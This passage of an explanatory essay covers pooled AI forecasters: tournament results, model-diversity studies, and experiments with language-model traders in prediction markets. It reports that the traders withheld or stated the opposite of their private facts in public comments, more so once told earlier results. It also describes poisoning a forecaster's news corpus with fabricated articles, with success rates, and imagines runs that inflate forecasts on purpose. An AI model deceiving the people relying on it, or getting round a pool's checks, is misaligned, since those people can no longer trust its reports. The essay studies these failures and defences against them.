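Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, and the last interval is estimated from that p-value. The bots have closed much of the gap since mid-2025, but the summer data are also consistent with either side leading by several points.

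Pooling seems to have helped the bots more than the people. Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten on the summer leaderboard of individuals, yet the bot and Pro teams scored almost the same. The scores combine calibration and resolution, so it is unclear which of the two improved.

### When more forecasters make the pool worse

A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, about as far behind the Pros as the ten best bots had been in 2024. Teams of 30 or more bots also did worse than the ten best. This is probably due to equal weighting, which gives a bot with an old model or a broken search tool as much influence as the winner. Some of the gap may also come from underconfidence, which rescaling could reduce.

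According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, most winning bots combine several forecasts, recalibrate the result and limit how extreme it can be. Winners also used more research sources, about 1.7 on average compared with 1.0 for the other bots. The ten best of the 274 bots had very likely each gained from pooling already, so the useful lesson from the 274 is which bots to pool.

A decision-maker needs past outcomes to select the best agents, but these can mislead if many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which a hidden coin toss decides whether every event in a contest has a chance of 2/3 or 1/3. A calibrated forecaster who can't see the coin says 50% each time, while one rival always says 67% and another always says 33%. If the contest is long enough, one of the rivals will almost certainly win.

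Suppose the hidden coin favours the forecaster who says 67%. That forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.222, against 0.25 for the calibrated one. In the next contest, with a fresh coin toss, the winner's expected score is 0.278. A decision-maker who promoted the winner would replace the better forecaster with the worse one. The same could happen in a season when every question depends on whether a war ends or a recession begins, so a record from several unrelated periods is more informative than one long record from a single season.

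### Forecasters that differ

Pooling good forecasters helps little if their forecasts are nearly the same. Suppose two models each have a Brier score of 0.20 and their forecasts always differ by ten percentage points. Each forecast is then five points from their average, so the average scores 0.20 − 0.05² = 0.1975. Suppose instead that one of them is replaced by a weaker model that scores 0.21 but always differs from the other by 30 points. The two scores average 0.205 and each forecast is 15 points from their average, so the pool scores 0.205 − 0.15² = 0.1825, which is better than with the stronger model.

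Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested pooled forecasts on 113 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. They used four general-purpose models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5) and a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b, that they had trained to forecast. Each pool contained five forecasts per question, with no more than three from any model, and they scored all 101 possible combinations. On their scale, always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100.

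The best team combined two forecasts from the trained model with one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. Removing Grok lowered the best possible score by about 1.7 points, although Grok was only third in accuracy on its own. Removing only Gemini or only GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were similar enough for one to replace the other. Mixing those two gained at most 0.6 points over the better one alone, while adding the trained model gained about 2.7.

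These figures probably overstate the winning team's performance, because Aitchison and colleagues chose the team and scored it on the same 113 questions. They give no confidence intervals and consider the order of the models' contributions more reliable than the sizes. With so few questions, even the order could be partly due to luck.

Their similarity measure compares forecasts with each other, so it doesn't measure error correlation. Two excellent forecasters agree because both are close to the right probability. Measuring errors against outcomes can also mislead. If two perfect forecasters both say 30% and the event happens, both are 70 points off, and their errors look completely redundant although neither made a mistake. The correlation of 0.62 that Li and colleagues found between models' squared errors includes such shared surprises, so it probably overstates how much the models duplicated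 one another. The formula for the effective number of agents requires errors relative to the best possible forecast, so this correlation can't be used in it directly.

A larger study supports the idea that weaker models can be useful in combination. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) arranged 70 language-model forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared questions. They identified the most accurate forecaster in each group, then combined pairs of weaker ones using weights learned from separate data. In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one of these pairs matched or beat the best forecaster, and in all 16 at least one pair came within 5% of the best forecaster's Brier score.

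Each group had about 70 candidate pairs on average, so finding one good pair in hindsight is easier than choosing it in advance. Peng and colleagues also found that adding models did not consistently help and that learning the weights mattered, so an equal-weight pool may miss much of the benefit.

They reported calibration separately from accuracy, using expected calibration error. This measure sorts forecasts into ten equal ranges and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the frequency of events in each. The successful pairs were generally well calibrated. Recalibrating the individual models could not generally explain the pairs' gains, which suggests that combining the forecasts also helped.

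### AI traders with private information

The forecasters in these benchmarks can mostly read the same news, but in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, the economist Spyros Galanis gives each agent different information. Three language models trade on whether a company's profits will exceed a target, in a market that uses Hanson's scoring rule. The answer depends on three facts, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The traders know how the facts determine the answer and who knows which fact. They trade in turn, one to three times each.

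At each of the four difficulty levels, three honest traders who shared what they knew could work out the answer with certainty. The table compares the markets with a plain average of the probabilities the traders should give before trading.

| Level | What each trader knows | The answer is "yes" if | Actual facts | Probability of the correct answer: average of initial beliefs | Probability of the correct answer: median market |
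|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two facts are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 75% | Almost 100% |
| Medium | One fact | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, no | 83% | Almost 100% |
| Hard | One fact | All three are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 25% | 73% |
| Very hard | The other two traders' facts | Exactly two are "yes" | Yes, yes, yes | 50% | 50% |

At the hard level, each trader starts with a probability of 25%, so averaging their estimates would strongly favor the wrong answer. A market can do better because traders learn from the price. The first trader sets the price to 25%. The second infers that the first trader's fact is "yes" and raises the price to 50%. The third infers that both earlier facts are "yes" and raises it to 100%.

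At the very hard level, traders must learn from a price that does not move. The facts are A, B and C. The first trader sees that B and C are both "yes", so the answer depends on A, and the right price is 50%. If B and C had both been "no", the first trader would have moved the price to zero, so everyone now knows that at least one of them is "yes".

The second trader sees A and C and also settles on 50%. If C had been "no", this trader would have known that B was "yes" and therefore known the answer. By leaving the price at 50%, the second trader reveals that C is "yes". The third trader, who sees that A and B are "yes", can then conclude that all three are "yes" and the answer is "no".

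Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with twelve teams drawn from eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In theory, traders who reason perfectly should reach the right price at all four levels of difficulty, but the median market did not. The models did well when they had to make only one or two inferences about one another and badly when they had to make more. People fail at roughly the same point in similar experiments.

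The medians also make the markets look more dependable than they were. Across all levels, the median squared error was 0.007, but the mean was 0.266, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. A minority of markets ended close to certainty in the wrong answer. At the very hard level, 30.3% of markets finished within ten points of the wrong extreme.

Even the 73% at the hard level may overstate skill. The correct answer was the same in every market at a given level, so a general tendency to push prices up would look like skill at the hard level, where the answer was always "yes". The weakest teams moved the price to about 75% at both the hard and the very hard levels, although the answer at the very hard level was always "no". The experiment also cannot measure calibration at any one level, since a forecaster who always said "yes" at the hard level would seem perfect.

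The traders lost an average of £46 each, but would have earned an average of £25 each if they had reasoned perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model to make a profit. More capable models earned more, but their profits fell as their rivals became more capable. Under Hanson's rule, the traders' combined losses mean that trading made the price less accurate on average, as measured by the market's logarithmic score.

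In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then among the most capable models. The next table shows the share of markets that ended within ten points of the correct answer.

| Level | Four most capable teams, January 2026 | Newer models, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

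At the very hard level, the newer models found the answer no more often but were less often badly wrong. Of their markets, 10.4% ended near the wrong extreme, compared with 30.3% for all the January teams, and 66.0% ended near 50%, compared with 37.6%. A price of 50% does less damage than a confident mistake but gives readers no information about the answer. Models released since April may manage the extra steps of reasoning.

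The experiment also set the opening price at 30%, 50% or 70%, a mild form of manipulation. This had no detectable average effect, though the test was too weak to rule one out. In the worst-performing very hard markets, final errors were larger when the opening price was closer to the truth, so an accurate opening price did not prevent large errors when traders misread one another.

### What the traders told one another

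In half of the markets, traders could also post public comments. Allowing comments did not make prices more accurate, even though three truthful comments would have settled the question. Each trader also wrote a private justification for every trade, which Galanis could compare with the comments its rivals saw.

Private messages averaged 83.5 words and public ones 40. Because a short comment can still be honest, Gemini 3 Flash also judged whether each comment revealed the trader's fact, withheld it or stated the opposite. Withholding and lying were more common at the three harder levels than at the easy one. Honest comments would have been most useful at those harder levels, where prices alone often failed. Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the traders, so it sometimes judged its own messages.

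A trader can profit later from a fact it keeps private, so withholding fits the agents' interests, but the timing suggests that they did not plan it. The first and second traders were hardly more open after their last trade, when a trader loses nothing by telling the truth. Truthful comments became more common in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when everyone knew the market would last nine rounds. The models seem to have reacted to which round it was without working out when they would trade again. The third trader always acted in these rounds, so the pattern may partly reflect that trader's position.

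Telling the traders about earlier markets made them less open. In a later set of 1,728 markets, Galanis told them the general results of the first set, including that comments had not affected accuracy and that more capable traders earned more. The gap between private and public messages grew by about 15 words, and the odds of a more deceptive comment rose by a factor of about 2.4. Prices became no more accurate. Both sets used the same models, but the researchers ran one set after the other, so this is slightly weaker evidence than a randomized comparison.

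The comments show that agents can withhold information without being told to deceive. These traders were instructed only to make a profit. An operator who wanted the answer and did not need a market could remove the motive to withhold by paying the three traders jointly for the accuracy of the final price, since each would then gain from sharing its fact.

### Planted evidence and planted agents

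Someone who controls what a forecasting agent reads can bias its forecasts without controlling the agent itself. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu (2026) added false articles to a collection of 17.4 million news items and asked three forecasting systems, built on small open models, to answer 500 questions from ForecastBench. The false articles shifted the forecasts, and adding more shifted them further. The name of the supposed publisher made no difference.

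One defence Lu tested is a form of pooling. The system makes a separate forecast from each article and then combines them, so one false article can affect only one forecast. An attacker can defeat this by supplying most of the articles, just as lying agents defeat a median once they are the majority. Publishing articles is much cheaper than gaining control of several companies' models.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (2026) tested the attack on several systems, including the AIA Forecaster. With one false article, forecasts followed the attacker's direction in 86% of cases. Adding a second false article that pointed the other way cut this to 44%. For the AIA Forecaster, the figures were 79% and 53%, so its additional searches and supervisor did not remove the problem.

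When the evidence conflicted, the forecasts usually stayed confident and followed whichever article the model found more convincing. A shift towards 50% would at least have warned the decision-maker. Averaging over repeated runs would not help much if every run uses the same articles.

In these attacks, the agents report what they believe based on false evidence. A direct test of strategic bias would use accurate evidence and give some of the pooled forecasters a stake in the answer. The closest experiments so far are Qiu and colleagues' test of peer prediction with deceptive language models and Guo and Kong's experiment with image classifiers that misreport, but neither involved forecasts of real events.

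The AIA Forecaster's results suggest what such a test might find. Suppose three of its ten runs deliberately inflated their forecasts by 30 percentage points each. The average would rise by nine points, which would add about 0.008 to the Brier score, almost twice the improvement gained from averaging ten runs. Using the median instead, the forecast would rise by about four points and the score by between 0.001 and 0.002, if the honest runs vary as much as they did on ForecastBench.

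With six such runs out of ten, the median would fail as well. The calculation cannot show how the supervisor would respond. The supervisor might notice that the high forecasts lacked evidence, or it might treat them as the majority view and look for evidence to support them.
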